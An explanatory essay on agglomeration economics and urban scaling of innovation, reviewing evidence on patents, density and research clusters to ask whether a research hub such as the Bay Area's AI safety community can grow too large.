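# Urban scaling of innovation, congestion costs and the limits of research hubs, with the case of AI safety

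## What would it mean for a research hub to have grown too large?

Agglomeration economies are the gains in output per person that come from working near many other people or firms. Congestion costs are the costs that rise as a place fills up, such as rents, land prices, travel time and crowded facilities. Urban economists explain the size of cities largely as a trade-off between the two. In *The Benefits and Costs of Cities*, Duranton (2020) calls this the "fundamental tradeoff" of the field, a term he takes from Masahisa Fujita and Jacques-François Thisse.

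Ordinary statistics show both the benefits and the costs of city size. *The benefits and costs of agglomeration* (Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, 2024) plots personal income against population for 384 American metropolitan areas in 2020. A city with twice as many residents tended to have about 5% more income per head. Patents per resident also rise with city size, but so do housing costs and commuting times.

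The trade-off applies to research fields as well as cities. AI safety, the research and policy work meant to prevent serious harm from advanced AI systems, is a small field with a large hub in the expensive San Francisco Bay Area. Anyone funding another researcher has to decide whether that person would achieve more there or somewhere cheaper. Most economic research on such questions covers inventors, wage earners and house prices, and hardly any covers AI safety researchers.

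### Clusters, hubs and elasticities

A cluster is the people who work in one research field in one metropolitan area. *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors* (Moretti, 2019) uses nearly the same definition for American inventors, grouping them by 179 city regions and five broad research fields. For each inventor, it measures cluster size as the number of other inventors in the same region and field, divided by the national total for that field. A hub is a cluster much larger than most others in its field. In 2007, the region around San Francisco and San Jose held 26.1% of the country's computer science inventors, about 867 times as many as the median cluster, Gainesville in Florida.

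Elasticity is the percentage change in one quantity when another rises by 1%. In Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias's income data it is 0.073, so a city with 1% more people has about 0.073% more income per head. A city with twice as many people has 2^0.073, or 1.052, times the income per head, which is 5.2% more, not 7.3%.

Physicists and complexity scientists who study cities usually describe the same pattern through totals. In their field, urban scaling, a city's total income or total patents equals a constant times its population raised to a power β, the scaling exponent. When β is above 1, the amount per person rises with population. The elasticity of output per person, written ε from here on, is β − 1, so an exponent of 1.07 for a city's total is equivalent to an elasticity of 0.07 per person.

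A spillover is the change in other people's output that a newcomer causes. Spillovers vary a lot in size. Moretti estimates that the presence of Microsoft's inventors in Seattle made other computer scientists there 8.06% more productive, while the average firm in the average city raised its neighbours' productivity in that field by 0.3%.

### Where the gains come from

Economists usually give three channels for the gains from agglomeration: sharing, matching and learning. The grouping comes from *Micro-foundations of Urban Agglomeration Economies* (Duranton and Puga, 2003).

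Their example of sharing is an ice hockey rink. Almost nobody would pay for a private rink, and nobody can build one at a thousandth of the scale, but a thousand people can share one. Congestion costs rise with the number of users, as too many of them want the ice at the same hour and some live too far away to come. A seminar series or a shared office works in much the same way.

Matching means that a larger pool of people and employers gives each side a better chance of finding a partner, and a better fit. Learning covers how people produce new knowledge, pass it on and build skill. In 1890 Alfred Marshall listed the sources of these gains as skilled labour, suppliers and the spread of ideas. Duranton and Puga regrouped them because the same matching model could describe any item on Marshall's list, depending on whether the things being matched are called workers, parts or ideas.

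The channels are hard to tell apart in data because, as Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias point out, all of them predict that similar firms will gather in one place. The existence of a hub is therefore not evidence for one channel over another.

### One more person

Economists often compress all of this into one formula for the total output Y of a cluster of n people:

Y = A·n^(1+ε)

A stands for everything else that makes people in that place productive. Duranton and Puga derive the formula from a model of specialised suppliers. Each supplier has a fixed cost, and free entry drives all of them to the same size, so doubling the number of workers doubles the number of suppliers without making them any bigger. Final producers get more out of their inputs when those inputs are more varied, so output more than doubles, and ε measures the size of this gain. With ε at 0.07, twice the workers make about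 2.1 times the output.

That derivation is about suppliers to a manufacturer and does not cover ideas. For a research field, the formula is a convenient summary that fits only if output per person rises by a constant percentage for each 1% increase in size.

Dividing total output Y by n gives the average product, or output per person, A·n^ε. The marginal product is the extra total output when one more person joins, which is the derivative of Y, (1+ε)·A·n^ε. The newcomer produces A·n^ε of this, like everyone else, and the remaining ε·A·n^ε is the spillover, the increase in colleagues' output.

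Take two clusters in the same field, one of 100 people and one of 1,000. Let ε be 0.07, about what Moretti estimates for inventors' patents, and choose A so that each person in the small cluster produces 10 units of work a year.

| | Cluster of 100 | Cluster of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Output per person | 10.00 | 11.75 |
| Spillover from one newcomer | 0.70 | 0.82 |
| Newcomer's whole contribution | 10.70 | 12.57 |
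| Rise in each colleague's output | 0.07% | 0.007% |

If one researcher moves from the small cluster to the large one, the field's total output rises by 1.87 units. Nearly all of this is the 1.75-unit increase in the mover's own output. The old colleagues lose 0.70 and the new colleagues gain 0.82, so the spillovers almost cancel. In this example, the best location for a researcher therefore depends mostly on how much the neighbours raise the researcher's own output, whereas discussions of hubs tend to focus on the benefit to the neighbours.

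The split also explains why a hub's present size is poor evidence that the size is right. Duranton notes that workers choose a place by the average spillover they expect to receive there and ignore what they add for others, which would leave hubs too small. Residents also consider the travel times they will face but ignore the delay they cause everyone else, which would leave hubs too large. Duranton concludes that the overall effect is unknown.

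### Three things "diminishing returns" can mean

Someone who says that a hub has reached diminishing returns could be making any of three claims.

One version is that each newcomer raises colleagues' output by a smaller percentage than the last newcomer did. This is almost certainly true, since under the formula the percentage is ε divided by n, which falls from 0.07% in the cluster of 100 to 0.007% in the cluster of 1,000. It is also the version that matches experience, because the thousandth colleague is much harder to notice than the tenth. But it is little help in deciding where the next researcher should go. The percentage is a tenth as large in the bigger cluster, but it applies to ten times as many people, each of whom produces more to begin with, so the total spillover is slightly higher.

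It could also mean that a newcomer adds less in the hub than in a smaller cluster after subtracting costs. Suppose that employing and housing a researcher costs the equivalent of 6 units of output a year in the small cluster and 9 in the hub. The newcomer then adds 4.70 units net in the small cluster and 3.57 in the hub, even though they produce more in the hub. If the hub's cost were 7.5, they would add 5.07 units net there, more than in the small cluster. The two places are equal when the hub costs 1.87 units more per researcher. A study of patents or papers alone cannot show whether a real hub is past that point, because the answer depends on prices.

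Whether a hub has grown too large also depends on whose costs count. Duranton points out that higher land prices are transfers, not true economic costs, because the landlord gains what the tenant loses. The economy as a whole loses through things like longer journeys, smaller homes and more expensive buildings. But a charity that pays Bay Area salaries so that its staff can afford Bay Area rents still loses that money.

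The remaining claim, and the strongest, is that a newcomer adds less to a large hub than the same person would add elsewhere, even before counting costs. This does not follow from the shrinking percentage gain to each colleague. As long as A and ε are the same in both places and ε is above zero, the newcomer's contribution, (1+ε)·A·n^ε, is larger wherever n is larger. In the table, each colleague's percentage gain is ten times smaller in the big cluster, but the newcomer still adds 17% more there.

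The claim can be true only if something in the formula differs between the places. A newcomer's total contribution equals output per person times one plus the elasticity at the cluster's current size. Suppose the gains from size stop at 200 people, so that output per person levels off at about 10.5 units. A newcomer to the cluster of 1,000 then adds 10.5 units and no spillover, while a newcomer to the cluster of 100 adds 10.7. People in the hub are still more productive on average, but the next person would add more outside it, so comparing only the averages would give the wrong answer.

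Whether elasticities behave like that is an empirical question, and theory allows several shapes. Moretti notes that size may bring little beyond some threshold, that a few extra inventors in a tiny cluster may achieve nothing until it reaches a critical size, or that both may be true, which would give an S-shaped curve. *The Economics of Place-Making Policies* (Edward Glaeser and Joshua Gottlieb, 2008) makes a related point about government aid to struggling regions. It argues that knowing spillovers exist is not enough to decide which places to subsidise, and that without a better understanding of how spillovers change with size, a policy that favours some places is as likely to reduce welfare as to raise it.

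Another problem is that ε may not measure a spillover at all. Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias stress that the same correlation would appear if more productive people preferred large cities, or if some natural advantage made a place both productive and populous. If the whole gap between 10 and 11.75 units came from abler people choosing the hub, moving a researcher there would change nobody's output, including the researcher's. The formula can predict the effect of adding one person only if the size of the cluster *causes* the higher output, and comparing large and small places cannot establish that by itself.

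### City population, density and cluster size

So far, n has meant the number of people in one field in one place. Many studies instead use the population of the whole metropolitan area, others use density, and writers often switch between the three as though they all meant "size".

A city's population can be a poor guide to the size of its research hub. In Moretti's data for 2007, Seattle had 8.2% of the country's computer-science inventors and New York had 9.2%, though New York has several times as many people. The Bay Area, also much smaller than New York, had nearly three times New York's share.

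Duranton and Puga (2020) write in *The Economics of Urban Density* that density boosts productivity and innovation and shortens typical trips, but makes living and moving in cities more costly. According to Gomez-Lievano and Fragkias, they think neither density nor population is an ideal measure of agglomeration, because a dense but tiny cluster is unlikely to produce strong gains and a worker at the far edge of a huge metropolis cannot use all of its job market. Simple density, total population over total area, is especially poor because it depends on how much countryside falls inside the boundary. Duranton prefers "experienced density", for example the number of people who live within 10 km of the average resident.

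Duranton reports that when economists include both density and land area in a regression on wages, the typical elasticity is 3–4% for density and 1–2% for area. So a city that doubles its population by becoming denser has roughly twice the wage gain of one that doubles by spreading out. The costs of growth are fairly low when a city can expand outwards and much higher when it has to become denser.

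Even with a single measure, results can depend on where the researcher draws the city's boundary. In *Defining urban agglomerations to detect agglomeration economies* (2016), wages were the most sensitive measure, and their link with city size rarely appeared once the analysis kept only urban clusters of at least 10,000 residents. Total income rose more than proportionately with population only among the larger cities, and only when the boundary was limited to their dense centres.

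A result about a city's population does not automatically apply to the size of a research field within it. If doubling a city's population goes with 5% more income per head, we cannot infer from this what would happen if the number of AI safety researchers there doubled. Doubling a field of a few hundred people in a metropolitan area of several million would increase the population by about a hundredth of one percent, too little to noticeably change rents or traffic. The newcomers would face congestion caused by millions of other people, and any benefit from proximity would come mostly from the few hundred in their field. The congestion the field could cause by itself would be in things used mainly by its own members, such as desks in a shared office or the time of its senior researchers.

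## How much more do large cities invent per person?

In American data, a metropolitan area with twice the population of another gets about 22% more patents per resident, almost entirely because a larger share of its residents are inventors. Patents per inventor hardly change. Researchers dispute whether the 22% figure holds outside the United States. The nearly flat output per inventor matters more for a research field, because its members are researchers wherever they live.

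### Fitting a line to cities

The usual estimate needs two numbers for each city, its population N and a total Y, such as the patents its residents obtained in a year. If Y = c·N^β, then taking logarithms of both sides gives

ln Y = ln c + β·ln N

This is the equation of a straight line. A researcher plots log patents against log population and finds the line with the smallest squared errors. The slope of that line is the exponent β. A city above the line has more patents than is typical for its size.

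In *Invention in the city*, Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky (2007) fitted the logarithm of patents against the logarithm of population for 331 metropolitan areas in the continental United States, using about 2.9 million patents from 1980 to 2001. They credited each patent to every metropolitan area where one of its inventors lived. Over the whole period the slope was 1.29, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.26 to 1.32. Separate fits for 1980, 1990 and 2000 gave 1.29, 1.25 and 1.26.

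Suppose a city of 500,000 people gets 500 patents a year. With an exponent of 1.29, a typical city of a million would get 500 × 2^1.29, or about 1,220, compared with 1,000 if patents grew in proportion to population. That is 22% more per resident, since 2^0.29 is about 1.22. The formula gives the same 22% for a doubling from 100,000 to 200,000 as for one from 5 million to 10 million. The method assumes this constant increase because it fits a straight line to the logarithms of patents and population.

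The exponent is higher than the typical value for social and economic totals, which *Mathematical models to explain the origin of urban scaling laws* (Ribeiro and Rybski, 2021) puts at about 1.15.

Population accounts for 72% of the variation in log patents, but much of this is only because big places have more of everything. Dividing both sides of the equation by population leaves the errors unchanged but removes most of the variation that the line explained. Based on the paper's figures, population accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in log patents per resident.

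Patenting per person varies enormously between cities. *Urban density and the rate of invention* (Carlino, Chatterjee and Hunt, 2007) reports that San Jose averaged 17 patents a year per 10,000 residents in the 1990s, more than 200 times the 0.07 in McAllen, Texas. An exponent of 1.29 implies that a city of 10 million produces less than four times as many patents per person as a city of 100,000. Larger cities tend to invent more per person, but size is a rather weak predictor of how inventive a city's residents are.

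### Does the slope depend on the map or the method?

Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky used the official American metropolitan areas. Other researchers have redrawn city boundaries and found other slopes. In *Constructing cities, deconstructing scaling laws* (2015), Arcaute and colleagues defined the cities of England and Wales in many ways by varying the cut-offs for density and commuting. They found only mild departures from simple proportion, according to the survey *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019). In *Diverse cities or the systematic paradox of urban scaling laws* (2017), Cottineau, Hatna and colleagues tried about 5,000 definitions of French cities and found that the same quantity could rise faster than population under one definition and slower under another.

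Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn (2013), defending scaling in *The hypothesis of urban scaling*, had already argued that bad boundaries tend to hide a true effect. If a statistician merges two separate cities of a million people each, the merged unit has twice the patents of either city, but a line with slope 1.29 implies 2.45 times as many for a real city of two million. The merged unit falls about 18% below the line, and enough such units at the top of the size range would pull the slope towards 1. Cutting a real city into pieces can also distort the slope, in either direction. Patent records give inventors' home addresses, so a boundary drawn tightly around an office district would miss the inventors who commute in.

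Bettencourt and Lobo (2015), in *Urban Scaling in Europe*, add that scaling theory makes predictions only for functional cities, not for municipalities or counties. A functional city is a centre and the places from which people commute to it.

This is a good answer to anyone who uses municipal boundaries. It is weaker against Arcaute and colleagues, whose definitions included commuting zones, and it would be circular if researchers chose a definition because the effect appeared under it. American metropolitan areas avoid that circularity because the Census Bureau defines them partly by commuting and does not use patent data.

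The estimate also depends on the statistical model. An ordinary straight-line fit on logarithms assumes that the scatter around the line is the same, in percentage terms, for small and large cities, which is unlikely for patent counts. The least inventive area in the American data had two patents in 1990, so one more would have been a 50% increase. Leitão, Miotto and colleagues (2016), in *Is this scaling nonlinear?*, tried several models in which the scatter varies with city size. Under some of them, patents in the United Kingdom and in OECD cities were compatible with an exponent of 1, which means no gain per resident.

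European samples are too small to settle the question. France has only 15 functional cities with more than 500,000 people. Bettencourt and Lobo's fitted line accounts for 98% of the variation in those cities' log GDP but only 43% of the variation in their log patents. Grenoble and Toulouse produce far more patents than their size would suggest, and Toulon far fewer. Bettencourt and Lobo address this by pooling cities from many countries after adjusting for national differences. The American sample is much larger, and the confidence interval for its scaling exponent excludes 1 by a wide margin, at least under the standard model.

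Even where the slope is clearly above 1, the true curve may not be a power law. Bettencourt, Lobo and Youn accept that another formula, Y = C·N·ln(N/N₀), fits American personal income just as well. Under this formula the elasticity of income per person is 1/ln(N/N₀), which shrinks as the city grows. With N₀ at about one person, as for American incomes in 2006, the elasticity is 0.087 in a city of 100,000 and 0.062 in a city of 10 million.

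They reject the logarithmic formula because it gives negative output for any place smaller than N₀, and because N₀ differs from one quantity to another and changes over time. Those are fair reasons to distrust it for very small towns, but they have little bearing on very large cities, where the choice between the two formulas determines whether returns appear to diminish.

Most of the evidence for a steep slope is American, and the United States may be unusual. Fritsch and Wyrwich (2021), in *Is innovation (increasingly) concentrated in large cities?*, compared 14 developed countries and found no general pattern. Patenting was heavily concentrated in large cities in the United States and South Korea, while the other countries varied widely. The American figure of 22% may therefore not apply to cities elsewhere.

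### More inventors or more productive ones?

Patents per resident equal inventors per resident multiplied by patents per inventor. A large city could lead on either, with different implications for a research hub. Bettencourt and colleagues separated the two by fitting the same kind of line to the number of inventors. They also fitted lines to employment in private research and development (R&D) firms and to "supercreative" jobs, Richard Florida's category for scientific, artistic, educational and entertainment work.

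| Total | Exponent | Change per resident when population doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Patents, 1980–2001 | 1.29 | +22% |
| Inventors, 1980–2001 | 1.24 | +18% |
| Private R&D employment, 2002 | 1.19 | +14% |
| Supercreative jobs, 1999–2001 | 1.15 | +11% |

Larger cities produce more patents per person mostly because a larger share of their residents are inventors. The authors also estimated directly how patents per inventor vary with population and found an elasticity of 0.028, which they could not distinguish from zero. Taken at face value, it means that a city twice the size produces 2% more patents per inventor.

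Large American cities have disproportionately many inventors, but the average inventor there patents about as much as one in a small city. A funder therefore cannot use the 22% to estimate how much a given researcher would gain by moving. The elasticity of output per inventor is a closer measure, and in this study it is close to zero. Moretti's data, which follow individual inventors over time, give a larger figure.

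The result depends on an unusual definition of an inventor, as somebody named on a patent that year. An engineer in a small city who tries for a decade and patents nothing is not counted. If large cities help such people get a first patent, the number of inventors rises but patents per inventor stay the same. The authors acknowledge that they cannot tell whether large areas attract inventors from elsewhere or turn potential inventors among their residents into actual ones.

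Patents per inventor also falls as teams grow, because a patent with five local inventors adds one patent and five inventors. The average fell from 1.03 in 1980 to 0.79 in 2000, while the average team grew from 1.64 to 2.52 people. Much larger teams in large cities could have hidden a productivity advantage there, but team size had almost no correlation with population, about 0.09 in each year.

Collaboration networks did not explain the pattern either. The authors mapped who had patented with whom in each area, expecting better-connected inventors to produce more. Patents rose less than proportionally with the number of connections, with an exponent of 0.82, and network density made almost no difference. They suspect that informal contact matters and that joint patents don't record it, which is plausible, but they did not measure informal contact.

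Patent counts may overstate how much more large cities invent. Taalbi and Martynovich (2024) compared patents with a count of innovations in Sweden from 1970 to 2014. Patents exaggerated the lead of cities, because urban firms are more likely to patent their inventions. Large cities could therefore have more "inventors" partly because more people there work for employers that file for patents.

Carlino and colleagues used American data to test a related worry, that firms in dense cities might patent inventions they would otherwise keep secret, because secrets may be harder to keep there. They added an index of how well secrecy works in each area's mix of industries to their regressions. It had no statistically significant effect, and the estimated effects of size and density remained. But the index would not detect other reasons for filing more. For example, a large urban firm might file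 more because it has its own patent lawyers.

### Where the figure 7/6 comes from

Bettencourt (2013), in *The Origins of Scaling in Cities*, tried to derive the exponent from the geometry of cities. In his model, output comes from encounters between people. Each person covers a certain amount of ground in the course of a day, so the number of people they meet depends on population density, N/L, where L is the city's land area. Total output is then proportional to the number of people times the number of encounters each of them has:

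Y ∝ N × (N/L) = N²/L

If land area grew in proportion to population, density and output per person would stay the same. If land area never grew, total output would rise with the square of population. The exponent therefore depends on how quickly land area grows with population.

Bettencourt fixes the rate of spread with a budget. For a place to work as one city, its residents must be able to reach any part of it, and the cost of doing so grows with the city's diameter, which is proportional to √L. What each person gains from encounters, which is proportional to N/L, has to cover that cost. Setting N/L proportional to √L gives

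L ∝ N^(2/3)

Land area then grows more slowly than population, so larger cities are denser. Substituting this area into the formula for output gives N^(2 − 2/3), or N^(4/3). Bettencourt considers this exponent too high.

The problem is that people do not meet at random all over a city's land. They move through streets and other shared networks. The refined model assumes that the city extends this network a little for each newcomer, by about the average distance between neighbours, √(L/N). The total area S of the network is then

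S ∝ N × √(L/N) = √(L·N) ∝ N^(5/6)

The last step uses the earlier result for L, since half of 2/3 plus half of 1 is 5/6. If encounters happen within S and not across all of L, output becomes

Y ∝ N²/S ∝ N^(2 − 5/6) = N^(7/6)

The derivation also assumes that the ground a person covers, multiplied by the average value of an encounter, does not change with city size. If residents of large cities tired of meeting people, or if the extra encounters were worth less, the exponent would be lower.

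An exponent of 7/6 implies 12% more output per resident when population doubles. The network predictions are close to American data. Total lane-miles of road in 415 urban areas scaled with an exponent of 0.849 ± 0.038, consistent with the predicted 5/6 (0.833). For economic output in 363 metropolitan areas in 2006, Bettencourt found an exponent of 1.126 ± 0.023, which is close to the predicted 7/6 (1.167), though 7/6 lies just outside the interval.

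Patents fit less well. The theory gives innovation the same exponent as economic output, and American patents have a much higher one. The model has some room to adjust, because the exponent depends on a number H that describes how thoroughly people move around their city:

β = 1 + H/(2·(H + 2))

When H is 1, the exponent is 7/6. When H is 0, people stay put and the gains from size vanish. Bettencourt and Lobo give 2 as the upper limit of H, where everyone uses the whole city and the exponent is 1.25. That is just below the patent study's interval of 1.26 to 1.32, so encounters of this kind cannot by themselves account for how steeply American patents rise with city size.

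Even a perfect match would not have shown that encounters are the cause. *Urban Scaling Laws* (2024) reports that nearly all researchers agree that human interaction drives the steep scaling of social and economic quantities. But Ribeiro and Rybski's review includes models that produce exponents above 1 in other ways. One of them, which needs no interaction, draws people's outputs independently at random and applies a selection process to them. This produces faster-than-proportional growth, though only in small populations.

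### Density and the best size for a city

Carlino and colleagues studied density as well as size. They related average patents per resident in 280 American metropolitan areas in the 1990s to jobs per square mile in 1989. They counted only urbanised land when calculating density, which made up 12% of the land in metropolitan counties in 1990, according to the working-paper version.

They also held many other things constant, including the share of adults with a degree, the mix of industries and technologies, university research spending and the number of private laboratories. The elasticity of patents per resident with respect to job density was then 0.195. The paper describes this as a gain of about 20% when density doubles, and later papers repeat the figure, but the exact gain is 2^0.195 − 1, or 14.5%. A second measure of density, with an elasticity of 0.169, gives 12%.

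Jobs might also move to places that are already inventive, which would raise their density. One test for this replaces each area's actual density with a value predicted from climate, terrain, local amenities such as museums, and older figures for land and employment. The elasticity was then 0.16 on one measure of density and 0.22 on the other, close to the original estimates. With land figures from 1970, the estimates were slightly larger but no longer statistically significant. The method works only if the predictors affect patents solely through density and size, which is more plausible for climate than for a city's employment twenty years earlier.

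When the paper's model allowed for a curved relationship with density, patents per resident peaked at 2,190 jobs per square mile, about the density of Baltimore or Philadelphia. Roughly three quarters of the areas in the sample were below that level. Patents per resident also peaked at a size of about 500,000 jobs or 750,000 people, roughly the population of Austin in 1990. By the paper's coefficients, an area with ten times that many jobs and the same density would have about 22% fewer patents per resident than one at that size.

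These peaks are imprecise. The confidence interval for the best density runs from 1,418 to 3,384 jobs per square mile, and for the best size from about 236,000 to 1.07 million jobs. The formula uses a squared term, which forces the curve to be a symmetrical hump on the logarithmic scale. If the true relationship rose and then levelled off, the formula could still show a peak followed by a decline. Only about a fifth of the areas lie above the estimated best size, so the decline is estimated from only a few dozen cities.

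Carlino and Hunt (2009), in *What Explains the Quantity and Quality of Local Inventive Activity?*, weighted each patent by the citations it received from later patents, a common indicator of value. The weighting raised the population at which gains from size ran out from about 720,000 to about 1.8 million, but the elasticity for density stayed near 0.22. A simple patent count therefore seems to undervalue what larger cities produce, which runs against the Swedish finding that patent counts overstate their inventiveness. Both can be true if large cities file more patents per invention and also produce more of the patents that others cite.

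Carlino and colleagues repeated the exercise using only the density of scientists and engineers, which matters most for a hub. The elasticity was 0.218, and the peak came at 57 scientists and engineers per square mile, a level that only about 8% of areas exceeded. The gains from density therefore lasted further up the range of American cities for scientists and engineers than for jobs in general. A hub like the Bay Area may well be among the few places beyond that peak. But the curve describes the average city and fits San Jose poorly, since San Jose had the highest patenting rate in the sample, more than eight times the average.

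These results are compatible with an exponent of 1.29 because the two studies measured different things. Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky did not control for other factors, because they wanted the average difference between large and small cities, whatever its source. Carlino and colleagues compared cities that were alike in education, industry and research spending, and without a squared term in their regressions, the size of an area had no significant effect. Education was by far the strongest factor, and a 10% rise in the share of graduates was associated with 8.6% more patents per resident. Much of the apparent effect of size is thus due to who lives in large cities, which fits the finding that those cities have more inventors of ordinary productivity.

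It is less clear whether inventors gain more from a large city or from a large local group in their own industry. Carlino and Hunt, in *Innovation Across U.S. Industries*, examined more than a dozen industries separately and found signs that both help, to a broadly similar degree. The local supply of educated workers was again perhaps the most important factor.

### Complex and unusual inventions

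A single exponent for all patents hides large differences between kinds of invention. Balland, Jara-Figueroa and colleagues (2020) found in *Complex economic activities concentrate in large cities* that patents in more complex technologies rise more steeply with city size. Mewes (2019) found in *Scaling of Atypical Knowledge Combinations in American Metropolitan Areas from 1836 to 2010* that patents combining types of technology that rarely appear together also rise more steeply with population. *Boosting, sorting and complexity* (Broekel, Knuepling and Mewes, 2023) extends the comparison beyond the United States and also links complex technologies to steeper scaling.

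One possible explanation, from a model in Ribeiro and Rybski's review, is that an activity takes place only where all the complementary factors it needs are present. A simple product might need two kinds of specialist, which most towns have, but a product that needs fifteen can be made only where all fifteen live, which is more likely in a larger population. In this model, the exponent is larger for activities that need more factors, even if people don't become more productive by talking to each other.

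A field that depends on rare combinations of skill might therefore gain more from a large city than the average across all patents suggests. But these studies count patents, so a greater tendency to file in large cities could inflate their exponents too. Firms also rely on patents more in some technologies than in others, which makes exponents hard to compare across fields.

*Cities and Ideas* (Packalen and Bhattacharya, 2015) analysed the text of American patents from 1836 to 2010 to see how recent the ideas behind each invention were. For most of the twentieth century, inventors in larger cities built on newer ideas than inventors elsewhere, but this advantage has eroded in recent decades.

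This is consistent with the steeper scaling of complex inventions. News of a new technique can reach a small city as fast as a large one, while the fifteen specialists needed to use it still live in the large one. On that reading, living in a hub helps a researcher less than it used to with hearing things first, but still helps with finding a collaborator who has an uncommon skill. Packalen and Bhattacharya's patent data end in 2010, before video calls became routine for working with such collaborators remotely.

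## Does a hub become more productive as people are added to it?

The comparisons so far are between large and small cities at a single date. A funder who adds a researcher to a hub needs to know how the hub's output changes as the hub grows. The best-known attempt to measure this for inventors is Moretti's, which is the source of the elasticity of 0.07 in the earlier example of two clusters.

The *American Economic Review*, which published Moretti's study, later published a critique of it, *The Effect of High-Tech Clusters on the Productivity of Top Inventors: Comment* (Wiebe, 2026). Wiebe corrected the two tests meant to show causation, and neither corrected test shows a significant effect. Prolific inventors in larger clusters still patent more, but it is again unclear whether cluster size is the cause.

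### Following one city over time

A cross-section compares many cities at one date, while a trajectory follows one city over the years. Marquis and Barthelemy (2026), in *Urban scaling and the dynamics of individual cities*, derived the link between the two. Over a short window, usually five years, they fit a line to each city's own history:

y = α + β·x

Here x is the logarithm of the city's population and y is the logarithm of a total, such as its wage bill. The slope β is the city's own growth exponent. The intercept α sets the level of the line, so a city with a high α produces a lot for its size. The slope of a single line fitted across all the cities at one date is then

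average β + Cov(x, α)/Var(x) + Cov(x, (β − average β)·x)/Var(x)

"Cov" is covariance, which is positive when two quantities tend to be high in the same cities, and "Var" is variance, a measure of spread. The term with α is positive if larger cities start from a higher level. The next term is positive, roughly, if larger cities respond more strongly to growth. The slope across cities equals the average growth exponent only if both terms are zero or they cancel.

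Suppose a city of 100,000 people has an income of $40,000 per head and a city of a million has $54,000. Income per head doesn't change in either city when people arrive, so each has a growth exponent of 1. The larger city is richer for some other reason, such as a good harbour. A line through the two cities still has a slope of 1.13, and the extra 0.13 comes entirely from the term with α. If the small city grew to a million people, its income would stay at $40,000 per head, but anyone who read the slope as a law of growth would expect it to reach $54,000.

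Marquis and Barthelemy applied the formula to total wages in 363 American metropolitan areas from 1969 to 2015. The exponent across cities was 1.13 in 2006 and barely changed over the whole period. The average exponent for individual cities over time was between 4 and 5. Taken literally, this means that total wages in a city would have risen by 4–5% when its population grew by 1%.

Most of that gap probably comes from the passage of time. Bettencourt and several co-authors had warned in 2020 that exponents along a path can become very large when the quantity has a strong trend of its own. Suppose that wages per head rise everywhere by η a year, whatever happens to population, and that a city's population grows by γ a year. Its wage bill then grows by η plus 1.13 times γ, and dividing by γ gives the exponent along its path:

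path exponent ≈ 1.13 + η/γ

If wages rise by 3% a year regardless of city size and a city's population grows by 1% a year, its path exponent is 4.13, even though size has exactly the effect that the cross-section implies. If the population grows by only 0.1% a year, the exponent is about 31.

Marquis and Barthelemy think this distortion is absent from their own examples. That is plausible for built-up land, since a city does not spread just because a year has passed, but less plausible for wages, which rise nearly everywhere in nearly every year. Their wage results also fit the simpler explanation, because the path exponents and the cross-sectional exponent agree closely only in the period just after the 2008 crisis, when wage growth had stalled.

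They add that the two kinds of exponent tend to agree only after the national trend is removed, which they see as a weakness of such comparisons. But the trend should be removed when we ask what an extra researcher adds, because nobody thinks that a newcomer to a hub causes nationwide wage growth. In a 2020 study of more than 5,000 Brazilian cities, Ribeiro and colleagues removed the trend and found that the path exponents for GDP clustered around the cross-sectional one, while those for the length of the water network did not. In *Scaling trajectories of cities* (2019), Marc Keuschnigg found an exponent above 1 for wages across cities, but the paths of individual cities varied widely.

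The figure of 4–5 is therefore not evidence of enormous returns to growth, but the warning about cross-sections still holds. It also applies to Bettencourt's explanation of the exponent 7/6, in which output per head rises because larger cities are denser. Marquis and Barthelemy compared built-up area with population across 19 cities and found an exponent of only 0.5 to 0.7, so larger cities were denser. But when they followed each city over time, its area grew in proportion to its population, sometimes with a single change in density. In Bettencourt's model, that would mean no gain in output per head.

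### Able people or productive places?

Even after the national trend is removed, a hub's size and productivity may rise together without the added people causing the gain. Able people may move to large clusters, which economists call sorting, or a productive place may attract people, which is reverse causation. These explanations also apply to the productivity gap between large and small places.

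Researchers usually correct for sorting by following the same people over time. A regression can give each person a separate baseline, called a fixed effect, so that it compares them only with themselves at other times or places.

Checking for reverse causation requires a test like the one Carlino and colleagues ran on density, which uses a predicted value in place of the actual one. Economists call the variable used to make the prediction an instrumental variable, or instrument.

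Pierre-Philippe Combes, Gilles Duranton and two colleagues applied both remedies to France in 2010, in *Estimating Agglomeration Effects With History, Geology, and Worker Fixed-Effects*. History and geology serve as instruments because they shaped where people settled long ago but matter little to how productive an office is today. Moretti gives the elasticity implied by their estimates as 0.029, so a place with twice the density is about 2% more productive. That is somewhat below the 3–4% Duranton reports as typical for density.

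Sorting does not inflate the estimate for every group. When Moretti gave each inventor a separate baseline, the elasticity rose from 0.068 to 0.092. Given the other controls, the larger clusters had attracted inventors who were slightly less productive than average in ways the data do not record. He calls this surprising.

### What Moretti estimated

Moretti followed 109,846 inventors between 1971 and 2007, all from the top tenth by number of patents over that period. Patent records give an inventor's address only in years when he or she files, and prolific inventors file in most years. When several people shared a patent, he credited each of them with an equal fraction. His regression has the form

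ln(patents in a year) = ε·ln(cluster size) + baselines

The baselines cover each inventor, each firm, each field in each city, each city in each year, and several similar combinations. A new airport or a rise in rents affects every field in a city, so the baseline for that city and year accounts for it. The remaining variation comes from inventors who move, and from clusters that grow or shrink relative to other fields in the same city.

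With all of these controls, the elasticity ε is 0.0676, with a 95% interval of about 0.04 to 0.095. This implies that a computer scientist who moved from the median cluster, Gainesville, to Richmond in Virginia would produce 12% more patents a year, and one who moved from Gainesville to the Bay Area would produce 58% more.

These figures describe prolific inventors only. Moretti repeated the estimate with different cut-offs:

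| Inventors included | Elasticity | Change in patents per inventor when the cluster doubles |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.018 | +1.3% |
| Top 25% | 0.037 | +2.6% |
| Top 10% | 0.067 | +4.7% |
| Top 5% | 0.102 | +7.3% |
| Top 1% | 0.250 | +19% |
| Top 0.5% | 0.274 | +21% |

For all inventors together, the elasticity is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Bettencourt, Lobo and Strumsky likewise found that output per inventor is nearly constant across cities of different sizes. In Wiebe's appendix, the elasticity for the least prolific 90% of inventors is −0.035 and statistically significant. He suggests that larger clusters crowd these inventors out.

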